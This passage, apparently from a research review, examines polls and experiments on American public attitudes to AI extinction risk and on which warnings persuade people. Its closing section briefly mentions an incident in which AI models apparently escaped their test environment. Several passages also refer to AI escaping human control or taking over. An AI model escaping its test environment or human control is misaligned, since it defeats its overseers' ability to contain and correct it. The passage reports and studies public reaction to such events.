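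Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico's pollsters asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 per cent chose, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Some of those who chose Politico's pause would probably have been content with a slower pace. Even so, caution was the more popular choice in both polls, and 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

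### Has AI become a priority?

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment among their worries. The survey came before most of the events and warnings described so far, so one might expect AI to have risen in the ranking since.

The importance Americans give AI has risen very little in the longest-running measure. Every month Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its July 2026 telephone survey of 1,200 adults, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Gallup has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew less than half of one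 per cent, or fewer than six people. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts that category at 1 per cent in August and September. This may be a real rise, but it amounts to a handful of respondents, and the category was also at 1 per cent in April. Gallup began its September interviews a week before Coxon's post, so that figure can reflect only part of any effect the post had.

Gallup's question probably misses some concern about AI. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot may answer "unemployment", and someone angry that Congress has passed no AI law may answer "the government". The question is also about problems "today", and a person can expect a catastrophe in 2035 and still think rent is the most important problem now.

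Giving people a list that includes AI solves part of this problem, because they don't have to think of AI themselves. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second biggest of sixteen issues. AI was first for 1 per cent and second for 3 per cent. The cost of living was first or second for 46 per cent, and even the environment, which was not a leading issue that year, reached 6 per cent. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face attack, so it does not measure the effect of the summer's incidents.

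The most encouraging evidence for campaigners comes from the pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026). In early 2026, it ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues but found that no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion in the firm's polling. These findings are compatible, since AI can outrank several well-known issues and still be far from the top. Voters' concern about AI in the firm's results was also largely economic, as Gizmodo's headline suggests, so AI's growing importance to them doesn't necessarily mean they care more about extinction.

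Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues either. In an April survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 per cent of them put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living.

Polls that ask people to rate issues separately give a very different impression. In an AP-NORC survey reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce, and most also rated economic growth and the environment highly. Respondents didn't have to give up one goal for another. Gallup and Echelon make people choose between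 issues, as an election does, and AI then loses most of its support as a priority.

Two results from the ABC poll may explain this. While 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, and a problem that seems to affect society in general is easier to put off than a grocery bill. Also, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, and a voter who cares about the subject but sees no difference between the candidates has little reason to base their vote on it.

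### What more alarm would achieve

Comparing the polls on belief and priority gives a rough test of conviction. In September, 17 per cent of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while about 1 per cent named a problem related to technology in Gallup's poll. Even if everyone in that 1 per cent thought doom was almost certain, about 16 in 17 people with that belief would have named some other problem. The two samples differ, and Gallup's question has the faults already mentioned, but these would have to be enormous to explain the gap. Most people who say that doom is almost certain apparently do not treat it as an urgent threat to their own lives.

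A campaign that mainly aims to raise alarm therefore targets the part of public opinion where it has the least left to gain. A majority already accepts that the danger exists, and that majority did not grow measurably during a year of unusually loud warnings. Even if it grew from 62 to 72 per cent, a senator who ignored the issue would lose few votes as long as nearly all of those people based their votes on prices.

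Only 38 per cent told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, so campaigners could argue that AI might rise up the rankings if more people became seriously alarmed. The polls do not rule this out, but Gallup's figures for August and September do not support it.

Their better reply is that a movement does not need a majority to put AI first. One per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, while PauseAI's weekly sign-ups are in the hundreds. An organisation of that size needs more people to act on a belief they already hold, and warnings could help if they reach the worried minority and give them something to do. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular message makes people more likely to act.

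## Does reading about extinction risk change people's views?

People who read or watch a warning about extinction usually become a little more worried, and their support for regulation tends to rise too. However, several of the studies were small or had no control group, and the researchers measured the effects almost immediately afterward.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna Roniger ran one of the larger randomised experiments on this subject for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to read one of three articles about AI risk or to a control group. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it escaped human control. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved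 from fear to hope.

Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9 per cent chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. Her analysis suggests that the fear and hope articles worked in different ways. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, while readers of the hope article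 were more inclined to think regulation would be effective and to find the article credible.

Roniger's participants rated the fear article as less credible, which offset part of its effect on perceived risk. However, she randomised which article people read, not how credible they found it. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably find any warning more believable, so prior opinions may explain part of the link between credibility and concern. A researcher could test credibility more directly by giving two groups the same article, but including sources in only one version.

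The fear article did most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fearful feelings increased support for a pause and hopeful feelings reduced it, perhaps because people who think others are dealing with a problem see less need for one. A reassuring tone may therefore harm campaigns for a halt more than campaigns for a regulator. Both the fear and the hope article also made people more likely to say they would read about the risks or start a conversation about them within six months. These effects were fairly small, and Roniger did not check whether anyone did so.

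She asks readers to treat the results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she writes that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. Testing many things makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent if there are no real effects. The effect on perceived risk is less vulnerable to this problem because it appeared in all her measures of existential risk. Her explanations of how each article worked are less certain. She also wrote the articles herself and used only one for each tone, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

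Worrying more about AI does not always make people more supportive of regulation. Roniger noticed that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less willing to regulate it, presumably because many of them distrust federal agencies for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Stories about victims

Warnings about extinction may be at a disadvantage because there are no victims yet for a journalist to interview. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one of four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more. Readers found those stories more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis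 this accounted for the difference in concern.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in the future, which should encourage campaigners, because it suggests that harms that haven't happened yet can move people. But a single person poisoned by a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, and none of the four dangers involved AI escaping human control.

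The advantage of describing a single victim may also be small. Years of psychological research have produced mixed findings, and a pooled analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found an average correlation of only 0.05. This means the choice between a victim and a statistic explains about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. The three experiments best able to detect an effect found almost none.

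*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a newer method that casts people as the victims. An AI system helps them write stories about their own lives under different policies. The system's creators at the University of Michigan ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. One was on science funding, with 1,007 participants, and the other on satellite cybersecurity, with 894. Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A shift of 0.38 would move an average person to about the 65th percentile of the comparison group.

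The effects on policy attitudes differed much more. Compared with the expert's story, the personal one raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with a further control group that used the system to write about something unrelated, the effect was 0.67 for satellite security but only 0.10 for science funding, which could easily be chance. Although both dangers came to feel closer by almost the same amount, only one produced a clear rise in support for action. A vivid account of extinction might likewise make the danger feel closer without increasing support for a particular law.

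### Do some arguments work better than others?

The research group AI Impacts tested arguments more casually in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated again. Ten of the texts argued that AI poses a risk to humanity. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, although the pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

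In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent left them unchanged. The genuine arguments raised the average by about 1.3 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. This is weak evidence of persuasion. If about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

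The result is more puzzling because two of the arguments did worse at raising estimates than the control text, which was about music. Participants also rated the control text the third most compelling. One person gave an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that many of the responses were hard to make sense of. Arguments about human processes getting out of control, such as the speed of change or powerful tools in the wrong hands, did somewhat better than those about AI systems as hostile newcomers. But only about 45 people read each text, so this ranking could easily change in a second survey.

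Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a much more encouraging result from a pilot study. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about humans gradually losing control. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79 per cent said the reading had made them more concerned. The story about losing control had the highest average score, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

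How Wilson asked the question probably explains much of his high figure. He asked people after the reading whether it had affected their concern, without having measured their concern beforehand. The answers included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less". People who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family. AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after the reading and found that one person in five raised it. The two studies measured different things, since someone can become more worried without changing their estimate, but it is easier to get people to report a change in concern than to change their estimate.

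AI specialists' views changed even less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants responded best to Russell's text. One participant complained that their assigned reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

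Field suggests that specialists hold firm worldviews that a short text can't shift. He may be right, but only 87 participants continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small, a study would usually detect only a large difference. He also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned, which he takes as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation does not establish this, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one might also expect a clear explanation from Russell to have had a noticeable effect.

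### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of all the texts that AI Impacts tested, although public warnings often rely on the speaker's authority, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement did. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11. A commenter on the survey plausibly suggested that many participants may have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts. If so, citing a low expert estimate could reassure a worried audience.

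An experiment on another subject, AI's effect on the environment, varied the messenger. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans a positive message about that effect, a negative one or none. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered their ratings by about 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes that result could easily be chance.

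The negative message did not mention extinction, but it also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. People's opinions about one AI danger may influence their opinions about others. If so, a story about AI and electricity could make an audience more receptive to a warning about extinction.

This does not settle whether it matters who warns about extinction. Scientists and journalists are both familiar sources of news about electricity use, and most readers would not suspect either of having much to gain. A researcher who resigns and gives up a salary may be more convincing, while the head of an AI company may make people wonder about his motives. Testing this would require attributing the same extinction warning to each of them.

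### Surveys before and after a warning

Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults online before and after showing them news articles or videos about the dangers of AI, including interviews with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. She ran the study, which had no control group, for the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that published an account of it as *Paper Summary*. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than the articles did.

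Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. After the warning, an average of 40 per cent ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. This figure exaggerates the effect, because she counted every move upwards as a success and every move downwards as no effect. If people had changed their answers at random, some would still have moved up, and the warning would have appeared to work. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate avoids this problem because decreases lower the average. But it may still partly reflect a desire to give the expected answer, as in Wilson's pilot.

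*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

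The paper's abstract gives a more striking rise in the median, from 50 to 70 per cent. Attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range. The median can jump by 20 points if only a few people near the middle move to the next range, so the average is a better guide to the size of the change. In total, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

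Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and a persuasive talk might have led some attendees to decide they had known very little beforehand.

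The audience chose to attend, so the result may not apply equally to other people. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably curious about the danger or already worried about it. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Suppose that a tenth of a town would choose to attend such a talk and become 12 points more worried, while everyone else would become only 2 points more worried if made to listen. If the whole town heard the talk, the average increase would be 3 points, but a survey of only those who chose to attend would show 12.

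Self-selection can also hide an effect. Nearly everyone agreed with the global priority statement at the start, so agreement could rise by no more than 7 points. It rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Forty people completed the first survey but could not be matched to a second one. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the remaining answers would overstate the change. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the survey.

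Paid volunteers in online experiments are not typical of the public, but random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair. A before-and-after survey without a control group cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of answering the same question twice.

### How large are the shifts?

In studies that asked for a probability, the average answer rose by about 1 to 7 percentage points. The larger increases come from Georgiadis's study and the Harvard talk, neither of which had a control group. Roniger's experiment is better evidence that warnings change opinions. It also found a modest shift for most people, with a larger proportional change at the extremes.

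These shifts are small compared with the effects of how a question is asked. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they answered in other formats, perhaps because the buttons for very low probabilities made those answers seem more acceptable. A campaigner who finds a rise of a few points should therefore check that both surveys used the same wording and answer format.

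Policy views may also change less than beliefs. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative message lowered opinions of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. Support was already fairly high in the control group, and people's views on regulation also depend on things a paragraph about electricity can't change, such as their trust in government.

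Online experiments may underestimate the effect on people who read carefully. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in Germany, which found modest effects from describing AI in terms of progress or risk. In the first, 862 people read about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did, and those who read the progress version trusted AI more. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed the rule because it would have removed almost three-quarters of the participants. Some people may have had good reason to repeat an answer, but careless answers are much the same whichever text a person has read, so they make real differences between groups look smaller.

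On the other hand, experimenters pay people to read a whole article, while most people who come across one online see little more than the headline. Familiarity may also have reduced the effect since the first studies. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people in early 2023 or before to name three events that could cause human extinction, fewer than one in ten mentioned AI. Most Americans have now heard the warning, and the Harvard results suggest that people who already know the argument change their views less.

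A larger effect on opinion might not produce more action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI chatbots tried to change participants' attitudes or persuade them to take actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots succeeded at both, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Providing information helped change attitudes but did not seem to help change behaviour. The experiments were not about AI risk, but they suggest that the campaign message that raises the most concern may not prompt the most action.

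### Do any warnings backfire?

None of these studies found that a warning on its own made people less concerned on average. The clearest drop in concern came in the first round of AI Impacts' survey, which showed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. They did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

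This matters because the public usually hears a warning along with a reply. When a scientist says on television that AI may kill everyone, the next guest often says that this is science fiction. But counterarguments do not always reverse the effect. Kestin raised several at Harvard and the audience still became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. The commenter on AI Impacts' results had similarly proposed following each counterargument with a response.

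An average can also hide people who react against a message. In AI Impacts' main round, 15 per cent lowered their estimates, but the survey cannot show how many did so because of the argument. Some had probably forgotten their first answer, and those who used a slider would have struggled to pick the same number twice. Roniger's finding that readers trusted the fear article less is a better reason for concern, because a speaker who loses credibility may find it harder to persuade the same audience next time.

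A warning could also backfire by drawing attention away from present harms, though Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect in experiments described by the University of Zurich. Or it could leave people more worried but less willing to act, if they come to think that nothing will help. Researchers would not detect this by asking about risk and regulation, because someone who has given up can still give the highest score on both.

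### How long do the effects last?

None of the studies of extinction warnings followed people for long enough to show whether reading about extinction risk changes their views. Roniger, Wilson and AI Impacts asked their questions in the same survey that contained the reading, and Kestin and Soares asked theirs at the end of the event. Field lists the lack of a later measurement as a limitation of his study.

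The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted either, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect tended to last. If that held for its own participants, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4. This is only a guess, since the earlier research was not about AI. The effect may fade faster for a danger that people have no reason to think about in daily life, or it could last longer if they keep seeing it in the news.

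Measuring how long the effect lasts would not be difficult. Roniger asked people whether they intended to discuss AI risk within six months. A researcher could ask a similar group the same question, then contact them and a control group six months later to ask whether they had. Some people would not reply, and those who did might be the most interested, so the researcher would also have to check that both groups had lost similar numbers and kinds of people.

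National polls offer only indirect evidence. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, belief that AI could get out of control stayed level through the warnings of 2026. Each warning may have raised concern for a few days before the effect wore off, or the warnings may have had little effect because they mostly reached people who already agreed.

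## Do warnings about jobs and children move people more than warnings of extinction?

Americans who have to choose between warnings about AI tend to prefer those about jobs and children to those about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found this in October 2025, when they tested messages for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that campaigners should start with everyday harms, but their test measured what people thought of the messages, not what they did afterwards. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 were more encouraging for those who warn of catastrophe, because conservatives found the danger plausible once they heard about a real incident.

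### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. All 18 were of similar length, but some stated a risk plainly while others appealed to consensus or told a story. One of the stories, on mental health, read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

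Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk ranked last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so wording mattered least for that topic.

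Other evidence suggests that people care about AI's effects on jobs and children. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism*, 48 per cent of voters disagreed that chatbots can be good friends and companions for children, and only 8 per cent agreed. Greg Casar, a left-wing Democrat in Congress, said voters' main worry was whether AI would "devastate my economic future or my kids' economic future", according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*.

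In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". That claim has been repeated elsewhere, for example in *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

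### How maximum difference scaling works

Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages using maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. If asked to rate each message from one to five, many people will give most of them a four. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw four random messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times in all. The messages appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,500 times each.

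The simplest score is the number of times people chose a message as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could take your job" | 3,500 | 1,400 | 525 | (1,400 − 525) / 3,500 = 0.25 |
| "AI could end humanity" | 3,500 | 700 | 1,225 | (700 − 1,225) / 3,500 = −0.15 |

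Scores would range from −1, for a message that everyone always chose as worst, to 1, for one that everyone always chose as best. If people clicked at random, each message would be chosen as best as often as it was chosen as worst, a quarter of the time each, and would score about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues note that two of their mental health messages averaged zero because people chose them as best and worst almost equally often, which fits this formula.

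The scores only compare the messages with one another. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so if all eighteen messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero, however good or bad the messages are. In the invented example, the extinction message's score of −0.15 means that it did worse than the other messages, but it could still have made many people more worried than they were before. Measuring that effect would require a control group that saw no message, and this test had none.

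The same caution applies to rankings of political issues. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used the method to produce such a ranking. It shows where AI stood relative to other issues, but not how much people cared about it.

### Does the preferred message produce more action?

Respondents in the test were in effect predicting what would move them, not signing petitions or contacting representatives, and people are often poor judges of what moves them. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues also ran give a specific reason to doubt the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore take the highest-scoring theme seriously but deal with it privately.

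A campaign that ranks messages by average response can also miss the people it most needs. Suppose nine out of ten people prefer a message about jobs but would do nothing after reading it, while the tenth prefers a message about extinction and would phone a senator because of it. The jobs message would rank higher even though only the extinction message led to a call. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, and suggest that the AI safety community is unusual in this way. A small movement might still grow by finding more such people.

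Their earlier five-country survey identified two groups who are more likely than average to take civic action. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active users of AI who worry about their own jobs. The "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, sign petitions and worry about society as a whole. The message test doesn't show which messages these two groups prefer, because it used a different sample and compared groups by characteristics such as age, sex and vote.

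Each theme's result also depends on only three messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance would have little effect on its score, but three sentences cannot represent everything a campaigner might say about extinction. The therapist message alone pulled the mental health average well below zero. If only the wording mattered, existential risk would still come last one time in six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than tactics. They may be right, but a test with ten or twenty messages on each theme would be more convincing.

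*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a later British trial that tested similar themes in a different way. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults, measuring their willingness to act after they had read about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. This supports the American result for extinction, though jobs did less well than the American test might suggest. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole trial and does not show which text produced the most signatures.

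The same post contrasts the 300-strong London march with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Marching takes much more effort than signing, so the numbers are not comparable, but the petition shows that people will act on a local problem they have a real chance of solving.

### Why would extinction warnings do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thoughts of death, understand exponential growth poorly, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they are applying findings from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Their own message test provides some evidence, but not all of it supports their explanations.

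Trippenbach and colleagues infer from terror management theory that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, so that they dismiss it. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s. They proposed that reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Everyone then rates a writer who praises their country and one who criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic writer more strongly.

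The theory has a mixed record. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate average effect, but such an average will be too high if researchers publish successes more often than failures. Richard Klein and colleagues later organised Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment with 1,550 participants. The project did not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required, and that the effect appeared in some analyses that excluded them. The dispute makes the theory a weak basis for predicting how people will react to a message about AI.

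Even if the theory is correct and people cling to their existing views when they think about death, it doesn't necessarily follow that they will all dismiss the warning about AI. Some already distrust technology companies and might become more hostile to AI. The message test also fits the theory poorly, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. The focus groups were also willing to talk about death. When they discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press linked to chatbots.

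When Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in person, the Harvard audience did not dismiss it either. Kestin and Soares found that people raised their estimates of the risk and became more confident in them, whereas defensive listeners should have done the opposite. The two changes had a correlation of 0.29. However, the audience had chosen to come, and people who dislike thinking about death had probably stayed away.

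People tend to underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as great after three years. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes the same absolute increase every four months will expect it to be only 10 times as great. Psychologists have demonstrated this error since the 1970s, and it affects even educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think it explains why *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and others' scenario of rapid AI progress, attracted press attention but felt unrealistic to the public.

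Exponential growth bias is much better established than terror management theory, but it explains less than has been suggested. Warnings about future job losses depend on the same rapid progress, yet they ranked first in the test. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, so the bias has not prevented them from believing it. It might explain their lack of urgency, since a person can accept that the danger is real and still assume that it is several decades away.

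The explanation that best fits the ranking is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. People can relate more easily to losing a job than to an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. However, the original finding is about memory and does not show what makes people act. The explanation also works only if the self is understood broadly. The strongest response to the messages about jobs and children came from people aged 65 and over with adult children, and many of these parents must be retired. People without children ranked the theme of children second, apparently because they were thinking of relatives or of society. Such concern for others could in principle extend to the survival of humanity.

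Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no full nuclear war had happened. They reply that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the danger was not remote from human experience. If they are right, warnings about AI catastrophe should become more persuasive after a smaller event of the same kind.

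### The researchers' stake

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which all want more public pressure for AI regulation. They believe the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look bad. But they chose the messages and were arguing for a different strategy, and someone who expects an extinction message to fail may not write the best version of it. In a fairer test, a group such as ControlAI would write the extinction messages and a children's charity would write the ones about children.

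Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the extinction argument, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but worries about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. His complaint does not make the results of the message tests wrong. However, people may trust campaigners less if they learn that a message about jobs was really meant to recruit them to a campaign about extinction, and the tests did not measure this.

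### What happened when the warning had an example

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it. Researchers can see which sentences people responded to well or badly, and a moderator can then ask why. *UK Compass*, a British study that dial-tested five policy messages, found that the strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it.

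Engagious' script started with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and finally to regulation. In July, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious does not explain the difference. Conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular, or they may have wanted evidence rather than anyone's testimony.

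For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, including the models' escape from their test environment. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This fits the argument about *The Day After*, because participants could now picture a machine doing something its makers had not intended, even though nobody had died or lost control of a country.

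They also started mentioning films and television shows, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such stories make AI takeover look like fantasy. In its new script, Engagious admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and the firm thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. Mentioning a film may help a warning more when the speaker can follow it with a real event.

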